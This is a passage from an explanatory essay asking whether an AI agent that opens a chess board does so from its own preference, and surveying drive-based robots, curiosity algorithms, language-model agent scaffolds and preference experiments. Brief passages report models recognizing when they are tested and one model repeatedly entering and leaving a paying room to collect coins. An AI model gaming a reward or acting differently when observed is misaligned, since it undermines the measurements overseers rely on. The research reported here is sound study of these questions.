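where *t* is the number of time steps since somebody last met the need. The constant τ is 10 for thirst, 12 for hunger and 8 for curiosity, so curiosity falls fastest. Four steps after someone has met all three needs, thirst stands at 0.34, hunger at 0.36 and curiosity at 0.30. The deficits are 0.16, 0.14 and 0.20, and the largest puts Reachy into the state that its designers called "play".

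Reachy then babbles one of three nonsense words, and a human partner guesses whether it needs a drink, a cookie or a teddy bear. Reachy learns by trial and error which word brings which object, but it doesn't learn its needs. The researchers chose those, along with the set points and rates of decay, and tied curiosity to play. If they had swapped the teddy bear for a chess set and renamed the corresponding state "chess", the program would have worked the same way.

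Other designs take account of the surroundings. *[Social] Allostasis* (2025) describes simulated animals with set points of 0.7 for energy and 0.8 for company. The program weighs each deficit by how available the matching resource seems, so a hungry animal may seek contact first if a companion is beside it and no food is in sight. A robot built this way, with a mild need for play, might start playing chess because a board was in front of it.

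In these designs the link from need to activity is fixed. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, review a method that lets the machine learn the link. In their framework the reward comes from the machine's internal state, not directly from a designer. The drive *d* is the distance between all the internal variables and their set points, and the reward for an action is the reduction in that distance:

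*r* = *d*(before) − *d*(after).

Suppose an agent needs energy and mental exercise, each with a set point of 1, and their current levels are 0.7 and 0.6. Their distance from the set points is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. A game of chess that raises exercise to 1 and leaves energy unchanged reduces the distance to 0.3, for a reward of 0.2. A second game immediately afterwards would raise exercise to 1.4 and the distance back to 0.5, for a reward of −0.2. The agent can learn from these rewards to play when it needs exercise and stop when it has had enough. It can also learn to act in advance. Yoshida and colleagues describe a simulated animal that learned to shiver when it heard a bell that signalled cold, before its temperature had dropped.

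This agent's program contains no instruction to play chess, but someone decided that the agent would need mental exercise and how much of it a game supplies. Food changes an animal's blood sugar without anyone deciding that it should, while a game of chess affects a variable called "exercise" only if a programmer makes it do so. Yoshida and colleagues mention a proposal that people set themselves financial targets, which then work like set points. A chess player who aims for a rating of 2000 may be doing something similar, and unlike the agent, she picked the target herself.

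### Rewarding progress

Few people need chess the way they need food. Psychologists have long thought that exploring can be rewarding in itself, which they call intrinsic motivation. Engineers have tried to build this into machines as a reward that the system computes itself.

A machine built to seek surprise can get stuck on activities it can never learn to predict. It predicts the result of each possible action and takes the one it expects to predict worst. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) explains that such a robot might keep running into a wall, because it can never predict exactly how it will bounce. Given a choice between playing chess and watching a roulette wheel, it would keep watching the wheel, because the results stay unpredictable.

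Their remedy was to reward learning progress, the rate at which errors fall. For each activity *i*,

*LP*ᵢ = earlier average error − recent average error.

A roulette wheel then earns nothing, because the errors stay high, and neither does an activity that the machine has already mastered. One way to use the measure is to select each activity with a probability proportional to its progress:

*P*(*i*) = *LP*ᵢ / (sum of *LP* over all activities).

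An invented machine that can practise chess, Go or the piano shows how this works.

| Activity | Earlier error | Recent error | Progress | Chance of selection | Progress some weeks later | Chance of selection then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 83% | 0.01 | 5% |
| Go | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 11% | 0.18 | 90% |
| Piano | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 6% | 0.01 | 5% |

At first the machine is best at the piano and worst at Go, but it spends most of its time on chess because that is where it is improving. Some weeks later its chess has stopped improving and its Go has started to, so it switches to Go. Someone who saw only the log might conclude that it had come to love chess and then got bored with it.

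No line of code specifies a preference for chess, but people wrote the selection rule and the list of activities. They also decided how to measure errors, which affects what the machine chooses. If the programmer had scored the piano on a scale ten times as large, its progress would have been 0.10 instead of 0.01, and the chance of chess would have dropped from 83 to 56 per cent, even though the machine was learning exactly as before. Any claim that the machine likes chess better than the piano therefore depends partly on the programmer's choice of units.

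*CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018) used a version of the proportional rule for a simulated robot arm that could reach for a point, push a cube, pick one up or stack one on another. It measured success rates instead of errors, and counted declines as well as improvements so that the arm would go back to skills it was losing. It also made a share of the choices at random, which lets a machine detect when an activity it had stopped choosing has become learnable. If one fifth of its choices were random, the invented machine would choose chess 73 per cent of the time at first and 11 per cent later.

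### From the play mat to self-made goals

The 2007 experiment that made learning progress well known used AIBO, Sony's robot dog, on a baby's play mat. AIBO could turn its head, bash with a leg, and crouch to bite. Its sensors detected only whether an object was visible, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. It started with no information about which movements worked on which toys. After each action it compared its sensor readings with what it had predicted, and it kept a separate record of errors for each group of similar situations. Apart from some random actions, it always took the action from which it expected the most progress, rather than selecting actions in proportion to expected progress.

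In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in detail, the AIBO robot began by acting at random and then spent a while looking around. Next it bit in all directions, then bashed without aiming. It later concentrated on biting the toy it could bite, and finally on bashing the toy it could bash. Each run with the real robot took hours, so the researchers built a simulation from recorded data and ran it 200 times. The whole pattern, with looking first and aimless attempts before well-aimed ones, appeared in 34 per cent of the simulated runs.

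A simpler simulation tested whether the rule avoids noise. A wheeled robot could make sounds that affected a toy. Some pitches made the toy move at random, some made it jump to the robot, and some made it stand still, so that its distance depended on how the robot drove. The robot first learned to predict the toy's jumps, then turned to predicting its distance when it stood still, and rarely used the pitches that made it move at random. It learned the hard but learnable part about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random.

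AIBO selected movements, but a machine can also select results to aim at, which makes a longer chain of discoveries possible. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) describes a robot with a ball out of its reach. Its hand could push a joystick, the joystick moved a toy crane, and the crane could push the ball. Rewarding the robot only for moving the ball would have taken a very long time to work, because random arm movements almost never set off the whole chain. The researchers let it set its own goals for all the objects and practise whichever brought the most progress. While practising hand movements, it knocked the joystick, and it could then make progress by practising with the joystick. Within a few hours it could move the ball.

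Researchers call agents that select their own activities autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "end". *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a compact description of what to achieve, paired with a function that measures progress towards it. For chess, the description might be "the other king is trapped", and the function would check the board for this. Engineers give an ordinary agent both parts, while an autotelic agent generates its own goals and learning signals.

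The survey adds that engineers can often make an ordinary agent autotelic by moving the goal generator inside it. This makes the label less impressive than it sounds. Suppose a script on an engineer's laptop picks one of four tasks at random and sends it to a robot. If she copies the script into the robot's program, the robot generates its own goals but behaves exactly as before. The ball-moving robot is more interesting because what it practised next depended on what it had already learned.

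Keeping score is easy for three activities but harder for an agent whose goals are sentences, because it may have thousands of them. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) addressed this by training two versions of a language model. One acts in a small text world called Little-Zoo, and the other estimates how likely the first is to achieve any given goal. The change between an older estimate and the current one measures learning progress. At first the agent chooses all its goals at random, but the random share gradually falls to a fifth, and it samples the rest in proportion to learning progress. Because the estimator treats similar sentences alike, practice at one goal also updates the estimates for related ones. In a chess version, an agent that had just learned to give checkmate with a rook would also raise its estimate of its chances with a queen. Of the methods that Gaven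 and colleagues compared, only theirs enabled the agent to master the whole set of goals as the set grew. The researchers wrote Little-Zoo and chose its goals.

People may use a similar rule. Gaven and colleagues cite several experiments in which people who were free to choose what to learn tracked their own progress and used it to pick their goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that language models do not simply copy the human pattern. An engineer who wants a language model to choose goals by its learning progress may therefore have to build that in, as MAGELLAN does.

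### One cycle of a free-running agent

What most language-model agents do next depends on text. They have no drive variables and no measure of progress. Cloos and colleagues put agents named Eko on a simulated island, where they could walk, jump, and carry or throw objects. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) gave agents only a database for notes and a way to message a human operator. If such an agent also had a web browser, through which it could play chess, one cycle would run roughly as follows.

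1. The scaffold starts the input with the system prompt. Szeider's tells the agent that it has no external task and "can do what you want". Eko's opens with "You are a being living in your world", and a separate persona file describes it as curious and easily bored. Neither mentions chess, but an agent that reads that it is easily bored may be likelier to look for a game.
2. The scaffold adds the agent's notes and tells it what tools it has. If a note records an unfinished game, or one of the tools is a chess program, chess is in the input before the model has produced a word.
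3. The model computes the probabilities for the next token. The writing about chess in its training text, and any reward it received for being playful, would make "chess" a likelier continuation of "I have a free hour and could play".
4. Sampling turns these probabilities into a message, token by token, and "let's play chess" may win a close draw.
5. If the message contains a tool call, which is a command in a fixed format, the scaffold carries it out. Without one, "let's play chess" is only a sentence and no board opens.
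6. The result of the command comes back as more text. A page that the agent opened for some other reason may carry an advertisement for a chess site.
7. When the model ends its turn, the scaffold replies automatically. Eko received the message "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." In Szeider's design the agent's last output becomes a private note to itself, which opens the next cycle.

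The draw in step 4 depends on a setting called temperature. Suppose the model gives "chess" a probability of 0.5, "write" 0.3 and "rest" 0.2. At a temperature of 1, the procedure uses these probabilities unchanged. At any other temperature *T* above 0, it raises each to the power 1/*T* and rescales them so that they add up to 1. With *T* = 0.2, it picks chess 92 per cent of the time, and at 0 it always picks the most likely token. An experimenter can therefore turn a slight leaning towards chess into a near certainty by lowering the temperature, without changing the model's weights. Szeider ran the models at temperatures between 0 and 0.2.

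Notes can have a similar effect over a longer period. If an agent happens to play chess in its first hour and writes this down, every later session starts with chess in the input, so a chance choice could become a habit, as it sometimes does for people. The agents on the island did depend on their notes in this way. When Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of one technique from an agent's files, the average number of five-block towers it built in an hour fell from six to two.

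Even an agent's persistence may depend partly on the scaffold. Cloos and colleagues found that after a few hours in one session their agents did less and often fell into idle loops, so they restarted the session every hour and kept only the files. If an agent played chess for thirty hours under this setup, an observer would need to know about the restarts before concluding that it was keen to play.

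The people who build such agents decide very little about what the agent will do, compared with Reachy's designers. They don't list activities or score them. The agent can do whatever the model can describe and the tools can carry out. Szeider's agents, which could not run code, could have played chess with someone else only by sending their moves to the operator. But the builders choose the wording of the prompt, the tools, the temperature and the message that keeps the agent going, and other people trained the model.

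### Agents that propose their own tasks

Some scaffolds prompt the model to propose an activity rather than leaving one to emerge. The best-known example is Voyager (2023), the Minecraft agent that Martela credited with free will. Voyager gives a language model information about the agent's situation and prompts it to propose the next task, such as making a better pickaxe. The model then writes code to carry out the task, and Voyager saves working code as a skill to reuse. Its tasks tend to build on one another, as the ball-moving robot's did, but the language model's judgment of a sensible next step replaces the progress formula.

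*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), by Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, applies the approach outside a game. Its agent resembles Eko in that it proposes tasks for itself and keeps its memory in files. The important difference, as Cloos and colleagues point out, is that its scaffold includes a stage for generating tasks. An agent that proposes chess at this stage has come up with chess itself, but only after the scaffold prompted it to propose a task. Eko's prompts contain no such stage, and its agents still found things to do.

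In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues trained a model on tasks it proposed itself. The model wrote programming problems and then tried to solve them, while ordinary software ran the code to check the answers. The model received no reward for proposing a problem that it always solved or never solved, which is similar to rewarding learning progress. Unlike AlphaZero, which practised only the game its makers had chosen, this model made up its own problems, but a computer had to be able to check them by running code. A chess puzzle might therefore qualify, but playing chess for its own sake would not.

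### Chess off the menu

In all of these designs, people have made chess available to the machine, either by listing it as an activity or through the text that the model learned from. Removing chess from a list is easier than removing it from that text. Engineers could replace the list with a generator that builds goals from whatever the machine perceives, as the robot with the joystick did on a small scale. If they put a chess set on AIBO's mat, a robot with such a generator might learn to knock the pieces over, line them up or sort them by colour.

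A robot that learns by handling objects would be unlikely to discover chess, because it can't learn a convention, such as the rule that bishops move diagonally, by handling the pieces. It would have to watch people play, work out that their moves follow rules, and construct its own test for checkmate. It would then have picked up chess from the people around it, as human players do.

A language model's weights already contain the suggestion to play chess, and removing it would require training a new model on text without chess. Deleting the word "chess" would not be enough, because the game also appears in game records, novels, and everyday words such as "stalemate". Developers who removed every trace could leave the rules of chess in a folder with those of twenty other games absent from the training text, and see whether the model repeatedly returned to chess. An easier method is to use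 a game invented after the model's training ended.

Either way, the model would still have learned from its training text that games are a pleasant way to pass the time. Cloos and colleagues built an island that did not exist when their models were trained, and one of the agents still set up ten blocks and bowled at them. Developers could remove this influence only by cutting most of what people have written about leisure from the training text, and the resulting model might be unable to choose an activity for its free time.

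## What evidence would tell a machine's own choice from programmed behaviour

An open chess board is weak evidence that an agent wants to play. In case D, where the agent may do as it likes, its prompt, its training text, its scaffold or chance could each explain why it opened the board. But these explanations predict different results if someone changes the set-up and runs the agent again, so experiments can help separate them.

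### Five explanations of one chess board

| Explanation | What to change | What the explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt suggested chess | Remove every hint of games or leisure | The agent rarely or never plays |
| The model imitates what people write about free time | Give the agent another character, or the game an unfamiliar name | The activity changes with the character or the name |
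| The scaffold forces some activity | Let the agent stop, and send no message telling it to go on | The agent stops |
| Chance | Run the agent again with new random seeds | Other activities turn up about as often as chess |
| A stable preference for chess | Any of these, and also the price of playing | The agent still tends to play, and gives up something else to do so |

Chance is the easiest explanation to rule out. If an agent picked at random among five activities, with equal odds, the probability of it choosing chess in at least seven of ten runs would be less than one in a thousand. But that result would not distinguish a preference from the effect of a prompt that hints at chess, since the hint would have the same effect in every run.

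Imitation is much harder to exclude, because language models have learned from many descriptions of how people and fictional robots spend their free time, and clever machines in stories often play chess. *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026) reports on a study of 56 models by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. In one experiment, the models could choose repeatedly among several options, one of which delivered an input that the researchers had optimized to be as attractive as possible. The models came to choose that option most of the time. The philosopher Jeff Sebo told Gioino that it remains unclear whether such systems express actual feelings or play a character, "representing what a helpful assistant would feel in this situation."

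A preference that a model learned from human writing could still be stable and its own, just as a woman's love of chess is her own even if she got it from her grandmother. Imitation is an alternative explanation only if the activity comes from the character the model is playing rather than from the model itself. If an agent plays chess when its prompt describes a thoughtful AI, and goes fishing in a text game when its prompt describes a retired sailor, the prompts can explain both choices without supposing that the agent likes either activity.

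### Eight minutes alone with a puzzle

Psychologists face a similar problem when they study people. A student who solves puzzles in a laboratory may enjoy them or may only want to please the experimenter. Edward Deci dealt with this by having the experimenter leave the room. He reported three experiments, with 24, 24 and 8 undergraduates, in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971).

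*Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes the design. In the first experiment, 24 students fitted three-dimensional Soma pieces together to match drawings, in three sessions on different days. Partway through a session, the experimenter made an excuse and left for eight minutes. The students could continue with the puzzles, read magazines or do anything else, and an observer secretly timed how long they spent on the puzzles. In the second session, one group earned a dollar for each puzzle they solved. In the third, the experimenter told that group that the money had run out.

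According to *Monetary Reward Damages Intrinsic Drive*, by the consultancy Zviran, both groups spent an average of about 3.5 to 4 of the eight minutes on the puzzles in the first session. The paid group's average rose to about 5 minutes while it was being paid and fell to about 2.5 to 3 minutes after payment stopped. Deci concluded that payment had weakened the students' own interest. Zviran reports that the unpaid group's time held steady or rose slightly, while Ryan and colleagues report that it fell a little. Ryan and colleagues also consider the experiment much too small and its effect only marginally significant.

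Later experiments support the finding better than the original does. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies. Rewards for taking part in an activity lowered how much people later chose to do it by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing it by 0.36, and rewards for doing it well by 0.28.

Deci's method matters more to the chess question than his result. He measured interest by what people do when they are alone, have other things to do and expect no reward. But a student who has failed to solve the puzzle may keep at it out of hurt pride rather than interest. An experimenter can easily give an AI agent a break and other things to do, without offering a reward. Making the agent believe that nobody is watching is harder, because recent models often recognize tests.

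Deci's result would be less useful as a test. An experimenter could pay an agent for games of chess, stop paying, and see whether it then played less than before. But an agent whose weights stay the same would carry the effect of the payment only in its notes. A model might also reproduce the drop because it had learned about Deci's experiment from its training text. The absence of a drop would not count against a preference either, because many people go on enjoying work they were once paid for.

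### Making an animal pay

An animal's free choices show what it prefers but not how much it cares. Animal welfare researchers measure this by making the animal work for each option. In *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink* (2001), Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough gave caged mink access to extra compartments, including one with a pool, one with toys and one that was empty, and made the doors harder and harder to push open. The mink worked hardest to reach the pool. When the researchers shut the mink out of the pool, their levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose about as much as when they went without food.

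Researchers can also test a preference by seeing whether an animal will put up with something unpleasant to keep what it likes. In 2009, Appel and Elwood gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells and found that the crabs were more likely to leave a type of shell they liked less. A simple reflex to flee shocks would not depend on the type of shell.

Both experiments made the animal face something it had reason to avoid, since pushing a heavy door takes effort and a shock does harm. To test an agent's choice to play chess in the same way, researchers would first have to find something that the agent would rather avoid.

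### Bumblebees with balls

The biologist Gordon Burghardt proposed five criteria for recognizing play in animals whose feelings nobody can ask about. Behaviour counts as play only if it meets all five:

- It does not fully serve a practical purpose in the situation where it occurs.
- It is spontaneous, voluntary, pleasurable or done for its own sake. Any one of these is enough.
- It differs from the serious version of the same behaviour, for example by being exaggerated or incomplete.
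- The animal repeats it, but not in a rigidly fixed form.
- The animal does it when it is well fed, healthy and free from stress.

Dona, Solvi and colleagues (2022) applied these criteria to insects in *Do bumble bees play?* They gave 45 bumblebees a clear path to food, with small wooden balls on either side. The bees left the path to roll the balls, some only once and one 117 times, although this earned them no food. In another experiment, 42 bees could visit two chambers of different colours, only one of which contained balls. When the researchers later offered both colours without balls, the bees tended to choose the colour where the balls had been.

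That colour test would work well on an agent. An experimenter could put a chess program in one of two folders with meaningless names, let the agent explore both, and then offer it two new folders with the same names and unknown contents. If the agent opened the folder with the name previously used for the chess folder, it would be acting on its notes about the game, since nothing in the names suggests a game.

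Burghardt's criteria fit an AI agent less well than they fit an animal. One criterion is that play exaggerates or otherwise alters a serious behaviour, but chess has no serious version. Another is that the animal is free from pressures such as hunger. An agent doesn't get hungry, though unfinished work or repeated prompts to continue could count as pressure. The requirement that play must not be rigid is more useful, because it excludes an agent stuck in a loop, opening the same board and making the same three moves. An agent could meet every criterion and still be imitating a playful character, which is an unlikely explanation for a bumblebee's behaviour.

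### Models that must do what they pick

Asking a language model whether it likes chess shows only what it says about chess. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore had 20 models from ten providers choose between two tasks and then begin the one they chose.

In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 10 words or 20. Some tasks were tedious, like sorting or converting temperatures, while others were creative, like writing crossword clues. A model that chose only to minimise its output would take the shorter version equally often for both kinds of task. The models usually favoured the shorter version more strongly when the task was tedious, and this difference was larger in more capable models.

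In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora, a question-and-answer website, but Wang and colleagues added 20 "leisure" questions, derived by working backwards from what models wrote when free to write anything. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to all nine kinds of human question. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite kinds was typically more than 600 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. With a gap of 600 points, a model picks its favourite kind over its least favourite about 97 per cent of the time.

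Wang and colleagues argue that developers did not train many of these preferences on purpose, since companies want models that will do tedious work. This is a reasonable argument against deliberate training, but the models could still be imitating people, who often complain about boring work in writing. The researchers could not check whether the aversion was there before the models were trained as assistants, because they had no access to base models, which have only learned from text. The leisure result has a further weakness, because the questions the models picked call for the kind of text they produce most readily. Picking them may show only that the models have the same habits in two settings.

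An option's position also affected some models' choices. In the question experiment, six of the 20 models were so biased that they would pick the option in one position at least 76 per cent of the time if they had no other reason to choose. Wang and colleagues corrected for this in their rankings. Without such a correction, an agent could seem to prefer chess only because the chess folder was at the top of a list.

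Developers run similar tests on their own models before releasing them. *Task Preferences*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 between a task's difficulty and the model's preference for it. Mythos Preview was the first of six models tested to show a significant preference for tasks that gave it more freedom. Its favourites included ethical dilemmas and inventing fictional worlds. It chose a change meant to improve its own welfare over a small gain in helpfulness 83 per cent of the time.

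Preferences differ from one Claude model to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 preferred creative and narrative tasks more than Claude Opus 4.8 did. Anthropic also found that, unlike earlier models, Claude Sonnet 5 showed no aversion to tasks given in a cold or contemptuous tone. The newest results seem to follow the same pattern, since Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) found few surprises in the welfare assessment of Mythos 5.2. These differences suggest that training affects what a model prefers, but they don't show whether each model's preferences are stable.

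*The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) criticizes the welfare tests in Claude's system cards as tied to particular situations and interpreted afterwards, since a judge infers the model's self-image from what it did. That is a good reason to decide, before running a chess experiment, which results would count as a preference.

### Four rooms and some worthless coins

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, added prices to a test of this sort. They first prompted three Claude models, 300 times each, to name or talk about any topic they liked. Then they built a virtual corridor with four rooms and put 20 letters in each. One room held letters about the model's favourite topics, which for Claude Opus 4 included consciousness. The other three held coding problems, repetitive tasks and hostile criticism of the model. The researchers shuffled the rooms for every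 session and showed the model around before it began to choose.

In some sessions the agent could wander freely. In others, it received 200 coins after reading four letters and then had to pay to enter a room: 20 coins for its favourite topics, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks, and 2 for the criticism. In a third set, it earned coins for entering a room instead, 20 for the criticism and 2 for its favourite topics. Each model had ten sessions under each arrangement, for 90 in all. The table gives the average number of letters that two of the models read per session.

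| Arrangement | Opus 4: favourite topics | Opus 4: criticism | Sonnet 4: favourite topics | Sonnet 4: criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 4.6 | 2.0 | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Entry costs coins | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Entry earns coins | 3.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 4.6 |

Opus 4 read more about its favourite topics than about anything else under all three arrangements. Sonnet 4 strongly favoured them when entry was free, barely favoured them when entry cost coins, and switched to the criticism when that paid better. Sonnet 3.7 had no clear favourite even in the free sessions. When rooms paid, it repeatedly entered and left the one that paid most, collecting an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes.

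Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 therefore acted in line with the preferences they stated, at least when nothing hindered them. Their responses to prices are harder to interpret. Tagliabue and Dung argue that people usually buy much less of something when its price rises tenfold, so an agent that still visits the most expensive room must like it a lot. But the coins could not buy anything outside the rooms, and the researchers never told the agents whether to save them. One fee of 20 coins also gave access to every letter in the room, so an agent with 200 coins had little need to economize. By contrast, the mink in front of a heavy door had a real reason to stay where they were. Opus 4 also sometimes misjudged how many coins it had left, and Sonnet 4 often got stuck in loops, so a change in what the agents read did not always reflect a change in their preferences.

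### The same question in other words

Rewording a question is a simple way to check whether a model's answers are stable. In a separate experiment, Tagliabue and Dung gave three Claude models and an open model a well-being questionnaire with 42 statements on topics such as having a purpose in life. Total scores could range from 42 to 294. Opus 4 averaged 178 with the ordinary instructions, but 204 when it had to put its answers in a block of computer code. None of the four models kept the same score under every such harmless change, although each model's answers within a single version were usually consistent with one another.

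A model's choices can also depend on how the options are presented. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) compares how models from several companies chose between two options under two framings. Claude models never took option B under one framing and took it 71 per cent of the time under the other. For DeepSeek's models, the share rose only from 25 to 35 per cent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) is more favourable, finding that models have broadly stable and measurable preferences. However, how much a model valued an option could still change when the option was moved to another place in the menu, or when a third option was added that was plainly worse than one of the others. In a chess experiment, an agent might similarly value chess more, relative to writing a story, if the menu also included a chess program that kept crashing.

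*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports the strongest evidence against stable preferences in models. The researchers had Llama-3.3-70B state which of two countries it preferred in settings such as a news article, a school essay and a Reddit post. Changing the setting altered its answers far more than paraphrasing the instructions did. A preference that survives paraphrasing could therefore still be imitation, since a model playing a schoolchild will probably keep playing one when somebody rewords the assignment. To test for imitation, an experimenter also has to change the character the model is playing.

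### Changing what the buttons do

Preference tests look for a pattern in what an agent picks. Another approach is to interfere with the causes of its behaviour. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world in a different way.

Suppose a command named "blue" opens a chess board and a command named "green" opens a blank page. An agent has been using "blue". The experimenter swaps what the two commands do and tells the agent. If it used "blue" to play chess, it should switch to "green". The program in case C, which starts games at random moments, would keep sending "blue" and get blank pages.

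This test can distinguish an agent that acts to get a result from one that merely produces a familiar command, but it doesn't show why the agent wants the result. An assistant that believed its user hoped to see some chess would also switch to "green". If a system adapts only after retraining, the sensitivity to results belongs at least partly to the training process.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by MacDermott, Fox, Belardinelli and Everitt, turns a related idea into a number. One supposes that a system is pursuing a certain goal, and calculates how much better this predicts its actions than assuming that it acts at random. If an agent has four activities to choose from and picks at random, each has a probability of 0.25. Suppose that it actually picks chess 80 per cent of the time and divides the rest evenly. A model of the agent as somewhat reliably pursuing chess can match those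 figures, and its average advantage over guessing is

0.8 × log₂(0.8 / 0.25) + 0.2 × log₂(0.067 / 0.25) ≈ 0.96 bits per choice.

An agent that picked all four equally often would score 0, and one that always picked chess would score 2. But the goals "play chess" and "do what a clever robot in a story would do" earn the same score as long as they predict the same choices. The measure can distinguish them only if researchers test the agent in situations where the two goals lead to different actions. Researchers could also measure an agent's persistence. Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models used their abilities to pursue a goal the researchers had given them, and found that most did not use them fully. An agent that can play chess well but plays badly may not be trying very hard to win.

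An ablation removes one part of a set-up to find out what the behaviour depends on. Cloos and colleagues did this with parts of their island agents. For chess, an experimenter can delete a sentence from the prompt, erase chess from the agent's notes or remove the message that prompts it to continue. An experimenter with access to the developer's files can also compare the finished model with its base model, or with a copy that skipped a stage of training. If chess appears only after a stage that rewarded playfulness, that stage is probably part of the cause.

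Ablations bear directly on List's condition of control, but they are easy to overinterpret. If an agent stops playing chess when someone deletes its notes about the game, the notes may have been motivating it to play, or it may only have needed them to find the board. A person who loves chess will also miss a club meeting if she doesn't have the new address.

### Whether the model meant it

Asking the agent whether it opened the board on purpose might tell us more. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Jack Lindsey, Anthropic, 2025) describes a way to check such an answer against the model's internal state.

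Lindsey showed a Claude model a sentence, for example about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall, and asked for the first word that came to mind. He then wrote the reply himself, inserting an unrelated word such as "bread" as if the model had produced it. When he asked whether the model had meant to say this, it usually called the word an accident. He then repeated the procedure, but first found the pattern of activity that represents "bread" in the model's network and added it to the network's activity from before the reply. The model now tended to accept the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it.

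The model's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on whether "bread" fitted the conversation. Researchers could run a similar experiment by editing an agent's record to include a command that opens a chess board. If the agent disowned inserted commands and accepted as its own the ones it had produced, its claim to have opened a board on purpose would be more credible.

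The same experiment also shows how such a claim can go wrong. Lindsey's intervention resembles the button in Pereboom's Case 1, and the model took the result for its own intention. Introspection was also unreliable in a related test, where Claude Opus 4.1 noticed an inserted concept only about 20 per cent of the time. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 has repeatedly asked it to check the model's self-reports against evidence of its internal states, which seems sound advice regardless of what led the model to give it.

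### A protocol for chess

Each of these methods leaves some rival explanation standing, but a single experiment can combine them. It could go as follows.

1. Write a prompt that mentions no games, leisure or free time. Give the agent a command that ends the session, and send no message when it pauses.
2. Put twelve activities in twelve folders with meaningless names, and shuffle their order for every run. Include chess, a few other games, some writing and programming projects, and an empty folder. Let the agent look into all of them before it chooses.
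3. In half of the runs, offer the rules of chess under another name, with different names for the pieces and squares.
4. Find a tedious task that the agent reliably avoids, such as converting temperatures. Require it to do 0, 10, 40 or 160 conversions before each game.
5. In some runs, reward a different activity. For example, let the agent skip its next batch of conversions if it writes a story.
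6. Repeat everything with four characters: none, an accountant, a gardener and a ship's cook. Say nothing about whether any of them likes games.
7. Swap the folders' names partway through some sessions, and tell the agent which name now leads where.

With 25 runs for each combination of name, price and character, the main experiment would take 2 × 4 × 4 × 25 = 800 runs. The rewarded alternative and the swapped names would add more. Forced choices between two folders could supplement these runs. *Social Priors* (2026) has a suitable design, with every pair shown in both orders, an option to decline, and versions of a task that differ only in who benefits. In one version nobody will read the result, which is fairly close to Deci's empty room.

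Requiring conversions solves the problem with the coins, because conversions are something the agent has been seen to avoid. An agent with a moderate liking for chess should play often when a game requires no conversions, less often when it requires 40, and perhaps never when it requires 160. An agent that plays just as often regardless of the number might have an extreme passion for chess, but a habit that ignores consequences seems more likely.

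Renaming the game is the weakest part of the plan, because a capable model will probably recognize chess from its rules, even if the pieces are renamed too. Recognizing it does no harm if the model likes the game itself, since it should then play under either name. If it plays only when the folder is labelled "chess", it is probably responding to the word and what people have written about chess. A newly invented game of similar depth would help to distinguish a liking for chess from a liking for hard games in general.

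### What two passed tests are worth

Suppose that an agent goes on playing at 40 conversions and under all four characters. How much this should change anyone's mind depends on what they thought before and on how often an agent without a preference would do the same. In terms of odds, the rule is

odds afterwards = odds before × strength of first test × strength of second test.

The strength of a test is the probability of passing it with a stable preference, divided by the probability of passing it without one. Suppose that for every agent that opens a chess board out of a stable preference, 50 do so for some other reason. The prior odds are then 1 to 50, or about 2 per cent. Suppose also that an agent with the preference passes each test 60 per cent of the time, and an agent without it 10 per cent of the time. Each test then has a strength of 6. If the tests are independent, passing both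 gives

(1 / 50) × 6 × 6 = 36 / 50,

which is a probability of 36 / 86, or about 42 per cent. The agent has passed two fairly demanding tests, and it is still more likely than not that it has no stable preference for chess.

The tests may not be independent. An agent with no liking for chess might pass the price test because it repeats whatever comes first in its notes, and the same habit would help it pass the test with a new character. Suppose an agent without the preference has a 30 per cent chance of passing the second test once it has passed the first, while the chance for an agent with the preference stays at 60 per cent. The second test then has a strength of only 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. The odds become 12 to 50, and the probability falls from 42 to about 19 per cent. If every agent that passed the first test were certain to pass the second, the second would add nothing, and the probability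 would be about 11 per cent.

Five versions of the same preference questionnaire are weaker evidence than a preference test, a swap of commands and a look at the model's internal states, because tests that rely on different things are less likely to fail together. Failures also count, so an agent that passed one of two independent tests and failed the other would end up at about 5 per cent.

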